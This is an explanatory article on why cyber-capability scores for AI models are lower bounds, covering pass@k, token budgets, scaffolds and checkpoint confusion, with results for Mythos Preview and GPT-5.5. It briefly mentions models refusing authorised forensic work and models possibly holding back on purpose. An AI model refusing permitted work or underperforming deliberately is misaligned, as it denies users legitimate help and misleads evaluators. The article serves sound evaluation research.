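# Cyber evaluation results as lower bounds: how model version and test coverage limit what a score can claim

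## What does it mean to call a cyber score a lower bound?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can do the work of a cyberattack, such as finding a weakness in a program or taking over a network. AI developers and outside evaluators, including several government institutes, run these tests on new models. The result is usually a score, which is either the share of tasks the model solved or the share of attempts in which it reached the goal. Developers and evaluators often call the score a lower bound, or floor, meaning that the model can do at least this much and possibly much more. That claim holds only under a few conditions, which are easy to violate.

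One example is an April 2026 result from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it got through 22 of the 32 steps on average.

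From this result, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once an attacker has access to the network. The words "at least" make this a lower bound. The claim covers only systems like the simulated one, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also did not present 3 in 10 as the model's limit. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that cap.

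### The parts of a test

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, keeps a record of the attempt so far and prompts the model for the next step. The tester sets a token budget, the most text that the model may read and write in one attempt. The task is a target, usually a vulnerable program or network inside a sealed environment, plus whatever the tester tells the model about it. A scorer then decides whether the attempt succeeded.

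A task's difficulty depends heavily on the information that comes with it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes tests in which the model gets only a program's code, and easier versions in which it also gets a description of the flaw or the patch that the developers later published. Most scorers check only the outcome, because many methods can lead to the same break-in.

The protocol is everything the tester fixes: scaffold, budget, hints, feedback, number of attempts and scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union, uses the word in much the same way. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can through better prompts, tools or settings.

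Cyber tests come in a handful of types, which differ mainly in how much of an attack the model has to carry out.

| Type of test | What the model has to do | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Answer questions about security | The answer matches the key | Multiple-choice tests |
| Capture-the-flag task (CTF) | Break a small, self-contained system | The model recovers a hidden string, the flag | Cybench, 40 tasks from four competitions |
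| Reproducing a known flaw | Trigger a flaw from its description | The old version of the program crashes and the repaired one does not | CyberGym, 1,507 cases |
| Building an exploit | Turn a known flaw into control of a program | The model retrieves a flag that only unauthorised code can reach | ExploitGym, 898 cases |
| Cyber range | Link many steps across a simulated network | The model reaches the final goal, or some of the milestones on the way | The Last Ones, 32 steps |

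A success means something different in each row. A model that answers security questions well has shown knowledge but may be unable to use it. Solving a CTF shows a working skill, but only in isolation. Cyber ranges exist because real attacks chain several steps together, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of ranges, gives this as its reason for going beyond isolated CTFs and single flaws. Zeros are even harder to compare. Yan points out that if a scorer checks only the end result, a model that finds and triggers a flaw but fails to build the exploit gets the same zero as a model that never finds the flaw.

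### One attempt or several

Testers usually let a model try each task more than once, and the score then depends on how they count. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the usual way to estimate it. The tester runs n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, counts the c successes, and asks how likely a random selection of k attempts is to contain at least one of them:

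$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For a set of tasks, the tester averages this over all of them. With AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30%, pass@2 is 53% and pass@5 is 92%. Taking the 30% as exact and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83% for five attempts, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the pass@k formula assumes each attempt is an independent draw from the model and n is reasonably large relative to k. Ten attempts are few for estimating pass@5, so the 92% is a rough figure.

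The choice of k can change a score more than a change of model does. Codex, the early OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested on programming problems, solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle, someone who already knows which answers are right, pick the best of k attempts. That is unrealistic for a programmer who wants one good answer. In a cyberattack, though, the intruder can often tell which attempt worked by whether it got them in, so pass@k is a fair measure as long as failed attempts have no consequences. Against a defended network they may well have some, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

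*CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for security work, objects to tables that mix pass@12 results with pass@1 results obtained on a fixed budget. OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 models give CTF results as pass@12, drawn from 16 runs, and *CT0* calls these figures "upper bounds". NAAIMES also describes adjusting prompts to measure the upper bound of a model's capability. In both cases, the phrase refers to the best result testers obtained. A better method might produce a higher one, so these figures are still lower bounds on what the model can do.

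### Why the score cannot exceed the capability

The argument behind the term takes three lines. Fix one model version m and one task t, and state the resources R that anyone may spend: so many tokens, such and such tools and hints, so many attempts. Many protocols fit within those resources. Under each protocol p the model has a true success rate S_p, the share of successes that the tester would see after repeating the test without end. Call the best of these rates C:

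$$C(m,t) = \max_{p \,\in\, P(R)} S_p(m,t)$$

where P(R) is the set of all protocols that stay within R. The tester picked one protocol from this set and it has the true rate S. A maximum is never smaller than any of the numbers it ranges over, and therefore

$$S \le C.$$

The inequality doesn't show how far C is above S. The gap may be zero, or it may be nearly as large as C itself. Yan recounts a case with MHBench, a set of simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Under one scaffold, ten models succeeded on none of ten representative networks, where success meant capturing at least one critical asset. Under another scaffold, Incalmo, the same models succeeded on 6 to 9 of the ten. The score of zero under the first scaffold was a valid lower bound, but it gave no useful indication of what those models could do.

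No single method yields C, even with a fixed amount of computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, three of the six models, the newest among them, did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Although these were not cyber tasks, the results show that the best way to use a fixed token budget depends on the task and the model, so a tester who settles on one way will often get a score below C.

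This gap is separate from the effect of a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues plot success against tokens used. An attempt counts as 0 until the model solves the task and as 1 from then on, so the average over all attempts can only rise or stay flat. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies lower budgets to finished Cybench runs, which keeps the model, benchmark and run the same, and also finds that success rises with budget. Where the curve is still climbing at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues call the results "budget-censored lower bounds" because the cap cut the measurement short. On their suite of 71 CTFs, the curves of all ten models were still climbing at 50 million tokens.

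A climbing curve shows that C is higher for someone with more than 50 million tokens, but not whether the tester found the best protocol at 50 million. People who call a score a lower bound often mean that both more tokens and a better protocol could raise it. To judge how far the model might exceed the score, a reader needs to know which of the two they mean.

### Four conditions

In S ≤ C, both sides refer to the same model, task and resources. Anyone who quotes a score as a lower bound must make sure this is true in practice, and that the score counts what it is supposed to count.

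A score is a lower bound only if the successes it counts are real. If the scorer accepts a shortcut or a false report, the measured rate can exceed what the model can achieve. ExploitGym used two other AI models to review the records of the attempts and check that each exploit used the intended flaw rather than reaching the flag by an unrelated route.

A cyber score is a lower bound only for the checkpoint that was tested. Checkpoints are saved states of a model during or after training, and several can share one name. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. This was an improvement on the earlier checkpoint, but a newer checkpoint could also do worse.

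The tasks must be the same, or at least come from the same set. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set and can be expected to do about as well on further questions from that set. Real-world tasks do not come from standard sets, so the 60% applies to them only if the questions represent them well. AISI states this condition in its own results. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

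Finally, the protocol must not give the model more resources than the claim covers. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview built 157 exploits with two hours per task and 204 with six. The 204 figure is a lower bound for someone who can give the model six hours per task, but it may be too high for someone who can give it only two. Feedback is also a resource. In the two AISI cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the models learned whether they had completed the task, so their scores are not lower bounds for settings without that feedback.

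Even when all four conditions hold, a measured score can exceed S. S is a true rate, which nobody observes. The tester has only an estimate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and it can fall above or below S. For example, a model with a true rate of 15% would succeed at least three times in about 18% of ten-attempt tests. Its measured score of 30% or more would then be above S, and perhaps above C too. This is a practical concern because *AgentCyberRange* reports that current systems show instability when testers repeat the same task. A careful tester with few runs therefore states the floor as the lower end of a confidence interval, which can be much lower than the score itself.

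### Successes, failures and rankings

If the scorer is right, a single completed attack is enough to show that the model can complete that attack under that protocol. Estimating how often it can do so takes many attempts. Some evaluators require more than one success before they credit the model with a task. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, require at least two successes in five attempts, to exclude lucky hits. That is sensible for tracking progress across generations of models. But for a defender a lucky hit is still a break-in, so counting a single success seems right.

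Failing a test does not show that a model lacks the capability. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned against reading this as weakness at such attacks. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test gave almost no evidence about how it would do in the industrial part. Models can also fail for other reasons, such as running out of budget or being given a prompt that suits them badly. NAAIMES notes that a prompt that works poorly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

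Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, described this limit early and in general terms. Their paper covers AI evaluations of every kind, and only some of its examples come from cybersecurity. They argue that completing a task proves a model has the capability, but that there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out the best a model can do. Their main example is old but still useful because the model stayed the same throughout. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers gave it a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

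A failure is evidence against a capability to the extent that a capable model would probably have succeeded under the same protocol. It is therefore weak evidence after one hurried attempt with a poor scaffold, and stronger evidence after a long and varied search in which the success curve has been flat for some time. Barnett and Thiergart write that, for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of the model, so an evaluator who is better at this than any attacker could in principle make a case that the danger is absent. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of this standard. Much of the argument over whether test results can justify releasing a model is about how far short they fall.

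Lower bounds alone cannot show which of two models is stronger. Suppose that model A scores 40% on a set of tasks and model B scores 60%, and that both scores are sound lower bounds. A's best achievable rate could still be 90% and B's 65%. Concluding that B is stronger would require an upper bound on A's rate below 60%, which such tests do not provide.

If both models went through the same protocol, the comparison still shows that B does better than A under that protocol, apart from sampling error. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to compare models at matched budgets, and over a wide range of them, because the order at one setting may not hold at another. CyberGym reports such a reversal between two models from 2025. With little or no reasoning before each step, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws and GPT-5 only 7.7%. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4 rose to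 19.3% and GPT-5 to 22.0%.

Equal scores do not show that two models are equally capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two models were indeed hard to tell apart on AISI's narrower cyber tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference in ability. On ExploitBench, a harder test built on 41 flaws in a browser component, Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

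## Why do developers and evaluators say that their scores understate the model?

Testers seldom claim to have found the best protocol for a model, and some say they did not look for it. McFadyen and colleagues used one general-purpose scaffold and a few simple aids, none tailored to a particular test, and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, present the test of 41 browser flaws on which Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5. They credit the most advanced steps of an attack only if they work in all three randomised rounds, and acknowledge that this gives too little credit to exploits that work some of the time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on tests that several government institutes ran together through NAAIMES, and warn that faults in the test machines may have lowered success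 rates.

A warning that a score understates the model is most useful when it names the cause, because different causes need different fixes. A larger token budget will not loosen a strict scoring rule or repair a broken test machine, and it may not help a model whose scaffold loses track of its earlier work.

### How a test misses what a model can do

An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, even if the model was one command away from the goal. Readers often cannot tell how tight the limit was. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, mainly model cards, launch posts and leaderboards, to see how the benchmarks in their study had been run. Forty-two gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit, and 34 did not say how many attempts the model had at each task. Few of the 61 sources concern cybersecurity.

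The scaffold can matter as much as the budget. ExploitBench grades attempts on five levels: reaching the flawed code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside the program's protective barrier, gaining wider control outside it, and taking over the program. With a plain scaffold, GPT-5.5 got as far as limited control on 13 of the 41 flaws. Lee and Brumley added a few automatic reminders for the model to hand in what it had, to concentrate on what was still reachable as its turns ran down, or to carry on if it stopped early. With these, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws. Under Codex, OpenAI's own command-line software, it gained limited control on 20 flaws and took over the program completely in one case, which it did not do under the other two set-ups. Each attempt under Codex cost about a fifth as much as with the plain scaffold.

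The reminders didn't help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8. Connection failures that cut attempts short also became about three times as common, so the reminders may not explain the whole drop. Mythos Preview went from 18 complete takeovers to 16, which could easily be chance with three attempts per flaw. Still, a tester who tuned the scaffold on GPT-5.5 and then used it for every model could have halved Gemini's score without noticing.

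The usefulness of a larger token budget also depends on the scaffold. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long attack soon exceeds it. The AISI runs that McFadyen and colleagues analyse used context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes. A budget of 50 million tokens would be largely useless without compaction or a similar method.

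A model can also fail to show a skill because it gets too few attempts. Seah and colleagues tested two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F, on Intercode, a set of 79 CTFs that were much easier for both models than Cybench. Each model had ten attempts at every task. Model F solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did so for 39. With only one attempt per task, about half the results would have depended on luck.

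A model can also score higher within a single attempt if it can submit more than one answer. On five tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues compared a model's first submitted answer with the best result it reached when it could keep submitting. The extra submissions raised the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the test. Part of the gain came without feedback on whether an answer was right.

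Refusals also produce zeros. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) writes that his company has seen leading models stop partway through authorised forensic work and cite their usage policy. A scorer that checks only the outcome records such a refusal as a failed attack. The zero may fairly describe the product customers can use, but it is weak evidence of what the underlying model could do with its cyber safeguards off. A model might also hold back on purpose, a separate problem that a larger budget would not fix.

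### What happened as the budget grew

The most detailed evidence on budgets in cyber tests comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who reanalysed attempts that AISI had already run. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026), had attempted AISI's suite of 71 CTFs. The tasks cover common skills, such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five of the models had also attempted The Last Ones, with five attempts each and up to 100 million tokens.

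Their curve of success against tokens has an exact form. For attempt i, let s_i be the credit it finally earned, which on a CTF is 1 or 0, and let κ_i be the number of tokens the model had used when it first earned that credit. With N attempts, and a factor **1** that switches from 0 to 1 at κ_i tokens, the curve is:

$$S_i(t) = s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

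Suppose a model attempts a task three times. It solves the task after 4 million tokens in one attempt, after 30 million in another, and never in the third. S_agg is then 0 up to 4 million tokens, one third between 4 and 30 million, and two thirds after that. A tester with a cap of 10 million tokens would report 33%, and one with a cap of 50 million would report 67%. For The Last Ones, the curve shows the average share of the 32 steps completed.

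What lies beyond the cap is unknown, but the slope just before it gives a hint. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The logarithm converts from a doubling, which is only about 0.3 of a tenfold step. In an invented example, a model has solved 60% of its tasks by 25 million tokens and 66% by 50 million. The last doubling added 6 points, and 6 divided by 0.301 is about 20, so the curve is rising at about 20 points per tenfold increase. At that pace, the model would reach 72% at 100 million tokens. The pace may not hold, and no curve can pass 100%, so g_cap measures the slope at the end of the measured range and does not forecast scores beyond it.

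All ten models were still improving on the CTFs, where growth of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens counted as a plateau. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off.

One point per tenfold increase in tokens is a low threshold. Each model made 355 attempts, five at each of 71 tasks, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.28 points. That gives a slope of 0.94, just below the threshold. Two such successes give 1.9, which meets it. On The Last Ones, one more step in one of the five attempts is enough to meet it. All ten models did, which is good evidence that 50 million tokens did not exhaust what they could do on these tasks. But this does not establish that any of them would have done much better with 500 million.

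McFadyen and colleagues give opposite explanations for the two flat curves on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had leveled off at a high average, though short of the full 32 steps. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview covered an earlier checkpoint, so its finding that the model was still making progress at 100 million tokens doesn't necessarily contradict the later flat curve.

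A flat curve also doesn't rule out a higher score under a different protocol. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points to the average score, but letting the models revise their answers added 14 points to the share that passed a set mark. Nearly all of that gain came within the first three submissions.

Extra tokens do not help on every kind of task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, nearly doubling the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help when a model can use them to search, revise, run tools and check its own work. Cyberattacks fit that description well because the model can try an idea and immediately see whether it worked.

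### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

The CTF results suggest that a tight token budget lowers newer models' scores more than older models' scores, so the scores may also understate progress over time. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's success rate rose with each tenfold increase in tokens, after it first passed 5%. They then ranked the models by steepness and by release date. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that the two orders agree perfectly, so newer models almost always gained more from additional tokens.

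Testing with a smaller token budget can understate the gap between two models. Suppose that at 50 million tokens an older model scores 50% and a newer one 80%, and that each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points to the older model's score and 25 to the newer one's. A tester who stops at 5 million tokens sees 40% and 55%. Both scores are valid lower bounds, but the newer model's measured lead is 15 points instead of 30.

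Wordiness does not explain this, because newer models write less than older ones on tasks they can solve. McFadyen and colleagues fitted regressions to separate three kinds of progress on the CTFs. Between the oldest and the newest model, the chance of solving a task of average difficulty at least twice rose by about 49 percentage points, with larger gains on harder tasks. Among the tasks that a model could solve at least twice, the share of successful attempts rose by about 22 percentage points. The number of tokens written to reach a solution fell to roughly a quarter.

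Newer models finish the easier tasks sooner, which helps their scores when the token budget is small. A small budget understates what a model can do mostly on the hard tasks. An older model fails these at any budget in the tested range, so a low cap doesn't lower its score on them. A newer model can solve some of them but may need tens of millions of tokens, so a low cap turns those successes into failures.

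An evaluator who keeps the same small budget every year to keep results comparable may therefore report slower progress than models are actually making. McFadyen and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve. They found the same pattern on a mathematics test and a test of command-line work, but it was weak or absent on the other three tests outside cybersecurity. The evaluator therefore has to check whether it holds for a particular cyber benchmark.

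### Where more budget did not help

The joint exercise led by NAAIMES members is a counterexample, although its main result at first looks like the effect of too small a token budget. Institutes from Britain, the European Union and Australia ran Models E and F on Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the Cybench tasks that it failed, Model E ran out of tokens about 81% of the time. Its success rate was only about 10%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

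Seah and colleagues report that doubling the budget to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to Model E on Cybench. Models E and F had both passed the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Model E seems to have gained so little from the extra tokens because it repeated itself. In 55% of its Intercode attempts, it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it gave the same command at least three times in a row. Model F instead gave up on about 40% of its failed attempts and seldom came near the limit.

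Running out of tokens is poor evidence that the limit caused the failure, because a stuck model will use up any budget it gets. Evaluators can test this by raising the limit and seeing whether the score changes, or by checking how far into existing runs the successes came. If nearly all of them came early, a larger budget is unlikely to add many.

Other changes to the protocol did little for these two models, and some made results worse. Two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning did not raise either model's score on either benchmark, and on Intercode they lowered Model E's success rate from about 68% to 62 or 63%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, also hurt Model E's performance. More elaborate elicitation therefore does not always yield a higher score.

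The two studies are compatible. AISI's CTF data come from leading proprietary models, while Models E and F were open models that failed about nine in ten attempts on Cybench. Their curves resemble Sonnet 4.5's curve on The Last Ones, which flattened early and at a low level. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models may respond differently, and that too low a token limit could hide part of what those models can do. The researchers recommend setting the limit beyond the point of diminishing returns, and finding that point in advance with a comparable model.

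Lee and Brumley's test limits turns instead of tokens. Each attempt gets 300 turns, and a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. None of the eight publicly available models took over the program under the plain scaffold. Lee and Brumley argue that these models failed because they lacked the necessary reasoning, not because of the turn limit. Failed attempts left widely varying numbers of turns unused instead of clustering at 300. Mythos Preview completed its 18 takeovers under the same limit, typically between turn 110 and turn 200.

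Mythos Preview's success shows only that 300 turns are enough for Mythos Preview, and a weaker model might need 1,000 to do the same thing. The unused turns are better evidence that the limit was high enough, but some models stop on their own, and a model that quits with half its turns left can still score well below what it could achieve. Lee and Brumley added the reminders for this reason, and with them GPT-5.5 went from 13 flaws to 22 at the level of limited control.

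They also argue that each level of the ladder takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, and take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is the obstacle. Their own account of Mythos Preview's successful attempts does not show such steep growth. The model passed the early stages within about 40 turns, had limited control of memory by turn 60 and finished by turn 200. If each level did take ten times as many turns, a 300-turn limit could easily stop a model partway up, so the argument would count against their conclusion.

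No attempt on ExploitBench ran beyond 300 turns, so the claim remains an inference. It is plausible for complete takeovers, since neither the reminders nor Codex brought a public model close to Mythos Preview. Public models produced one takeover across all the set-ups, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. The claim is much weaker for the middle of the ladder, where scores changed a good deal with the scaffold. A few 1,000-turn attempts on the flaws where GPT-5.5 came closest would test the claim directly.

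### Comparable scores or the highest score

Testers have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, and two reasonable aims conflict. Comparing models requires using the same protocol for all of them, but finding out how dangerous a model could be requires the highest lower bound testers can establish, which means more tokens, more attempts and a scaffold fitted to that model.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that results from a small, published budget are reproducible and comparable, while the best-of-many figures in developers' model cards are not. He tests models on Cybench, split into 171 subtasks, with one attempt and at most five steps per subtask and extended reasoning switched off. After each subtask, the model sees the correct answer before moving on. His argument has considerable merit, because another laboratory can cheaply repeat such a test to check the result, and no developer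 can gain an advantage by spending more on its own model.

In the resulting ranking, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solves 29.2% of the subtasks, behind Mistral Large 4 with 54.4% and alias3-max with 56.1%. Alias Robotics, the company where Mayoral-Vilches works, makes alias3-max. Five steps leave little room for the long searches in which AISI's curves were still rising, so the ranking shows which model does best in five steps but gives little evidence of which would do best in five hundred. Mayoral-Vilches reports that turning on extended reasoning changed the result of the two largest reference models by at most one subtask, which suggests that leaving it off did little harm.

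A fixed protocol can also put one model at a disadvantage relative to another. Kolibri-1, an open model with 78 billion parameters, solved only 5.3% of the subtasks. After examining the records, Mayoral-Vilches attributed the low score partly to aimless exploration and partly to the scaffold's answer parser, which extracts the model's final answer. To the extent that the parser lowered the score, the comparison measured how well the models suited the scaffold.

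Even the choice of what to fix is contentious, as the limits in these tests show.

| Test | Limit on one attempt | Attempts per task | What the score reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTF suite | 50 million tokens | 5 | Average success, as a curve over tokens |
| The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | 5 | Average share of steps, as a curve over tokens |
| Joint exercise on Cybench and Intercode | 2.5 or 5 million tokens | 10 | Average success |
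| ExploitBench | 300 turns | 3 | Highest level reached in any attempt |
| Cybench subtasks | 5 steps | 1 | Share of subtasks solved |

Lee and Brumley set their limit in turns because a limit on money penalises models with expensive providers and a time limit penalises those whose provider is slow that day. They point out that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. But the models they tested differed about threefold in how much text they wrote per turn, so a limit on turns favours models that do more in each one. A token limit has the opposite bias. Two tests with fixed budgets can therefore rank the same models differently, and neither ranking would show which model is more capable, because a score at either budget is only a lower bound.

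Maximum elicitation is expensive. An attempt by Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, so three attempts at each of the 41 flaws come to about $25,000 for one model under one scaffold. Elicitation also has no natural end, because a tester can always try another prompt or tool. The final score therefore depends on how long the tester kept trying, which is hard to report and harder to repeat. If developers put more effort into their own models than into their rivals' models, the resulting table will partly reflect that difference in effort.

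Testers can avoid much of this conflict over token budgets. One long run also gives the result for every smaller budget, because S_agg can be read off at any point before the cap. Long runs are expensive, but a tester who runs all models to 50 million tokens can report the score at 1 million for a fair comparison on a small budget and the score at 50 million as the floor. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, and they note that the low end indicates what people with few resources could do with a model, while the high end indicates what a well-funded group could do.

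There is no such shortcut for scaffolds, because you can't tell from a run under one scaffold how the model would have done under another. Lee and Brumley therefore publish separate results for the plain scaffold, the scaffold with reminders and, for GPT-5.5, the developer's own software. The plain scaffold's result is for comparison, and the best of the three is the better lower bound. Seah and colleagues suggest a precaution that takes less work: try several settings for each model on a few representative tasks, then run the full test with the best of them. Two models may then be tested under different settings, but that seems the right choice for judging risk, because a setting that suits one model badly makes that model look safer than it is.

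## Which version of the model does a result describe?

A tester has to know which version of a model they have before fitting a protocol to it, and the name alone often doesn't identify the version. Several checkpoints can share one name, and developers also change the software around a model after release without renaming it. Anyone who applies a score to a version other than the one tested needs a separate reason to believe the score still holds.

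### Two checkpoints called Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint in its April 2026 report completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. Even one completion of Cooling Tower would have mattered, because Epoch AI records none by any other model in ten attempts each.

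Epoch AI describes an "early" version of Mythos Preview, which came from an internal checkpoint, and an "April" version, which Anthropic gave to the partners in Project Glasswing on 7 April. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use the model to secure important software. The model in AISI's April report is probably the "early" version, and the "April" version is probably AISI's newer checkpoint. Epoch AI credits the "April" version with the three completions of Cooling Tower, whereas AISI's April report has none. This match is an inference from those counts, and Anthropic may have had more than two checkpoints in use.

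| | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's label (inferred match) | "Early" | "April" |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 |
| Who had it | Internal to Anthropic, plus testers | Project Glasswing partners |

If the match is right, AISI's April report understated the capabilities of the model that partners received that month. A reader could have concluded that Mythos Preview was unable to finish Cooling Tower, when organisations outside Anthropic already had a version that could.

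Epoch AI traces part of the public dispute over Mythos Preview to this mix-up. Some of the tests in which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview had used the early version. Epoch AI agrees that this version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so the sceptics were right about it, but Anthropic had given its partners a stronger version.

To compare the versions, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the progress of models since early 2025. The "April" version is about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), meaning that a model on trend would have reached its score 7 months later. GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the early version was level with GPT-5.5, the "April" version improved on it by roughly four months of progress at the usual pace. That estimate is rough because the interval for the "April"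 version is wide, but it suggests that two checkpoints with the same name can differ as much as flagship models from rival companies.

The index also shows how easily scores from the two versions can be mixed. The result for CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which models write rules for detecting attacks, comes from the early version, while the 18 complete takeovers on ExploitBench come from "April". A table that put both results in a single "Mythos Preview" column would not accurately describe either version.

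Most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding new ones, so it used public records. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the rise, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Because the model and the credits arrived together, the rise doesn't show how much this version of the model contributed. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. At curl, a code library that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them is much less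 certain.

### Why the floor does not carry over to the next checkpoint

As before, S is the true success rate under the tester's protocol and C the best rate within the same resources. Let m₁ be the tested checkpoint and m₂ a later one. An old score carries over safely if

$$S(m_1,t) \le C(m_1,t) \le C(m_2,t)$$

The inequality on the left always holds. The one on the right is the assumption that nothing done to the model after the test made it worse at this task. Developers train to improve their models, so the assumption is often reasonable. But training on one skill can damage another, and refusal training is meant to make a model less willing to attack. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose about changes to released models, also counts distillation and quantization among the changes to the model itself. In distillation, a developer trains a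 model to imitate another, usually larger, model. Quantization means storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. Either can make the model somewhat less capable.

A lower bound from an earlier checkpoint can still hold after the model loses skill, if the original test understated the model's ability by enough. Suppose a checkpoint scores 30% but could have reached 70% under the best protocol, and further training lowers that best rate to 50%. The 30% is still a valid lower bound for the new checkpoint. If the tester had used the best protocol and reported 70%, that figure would now be too high. A more thorough test therefore gives a more informative lower bound, but a smaller loss of skill can make it false.

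The more worrying case for safety is when the new checkpoint is stronger. The old score is still a valid lower bound, but it understates what the new checkpoint can do. An old failure is even weaker evidence of what the new checkpoint can't do, as the two results on Cooling Tower show.

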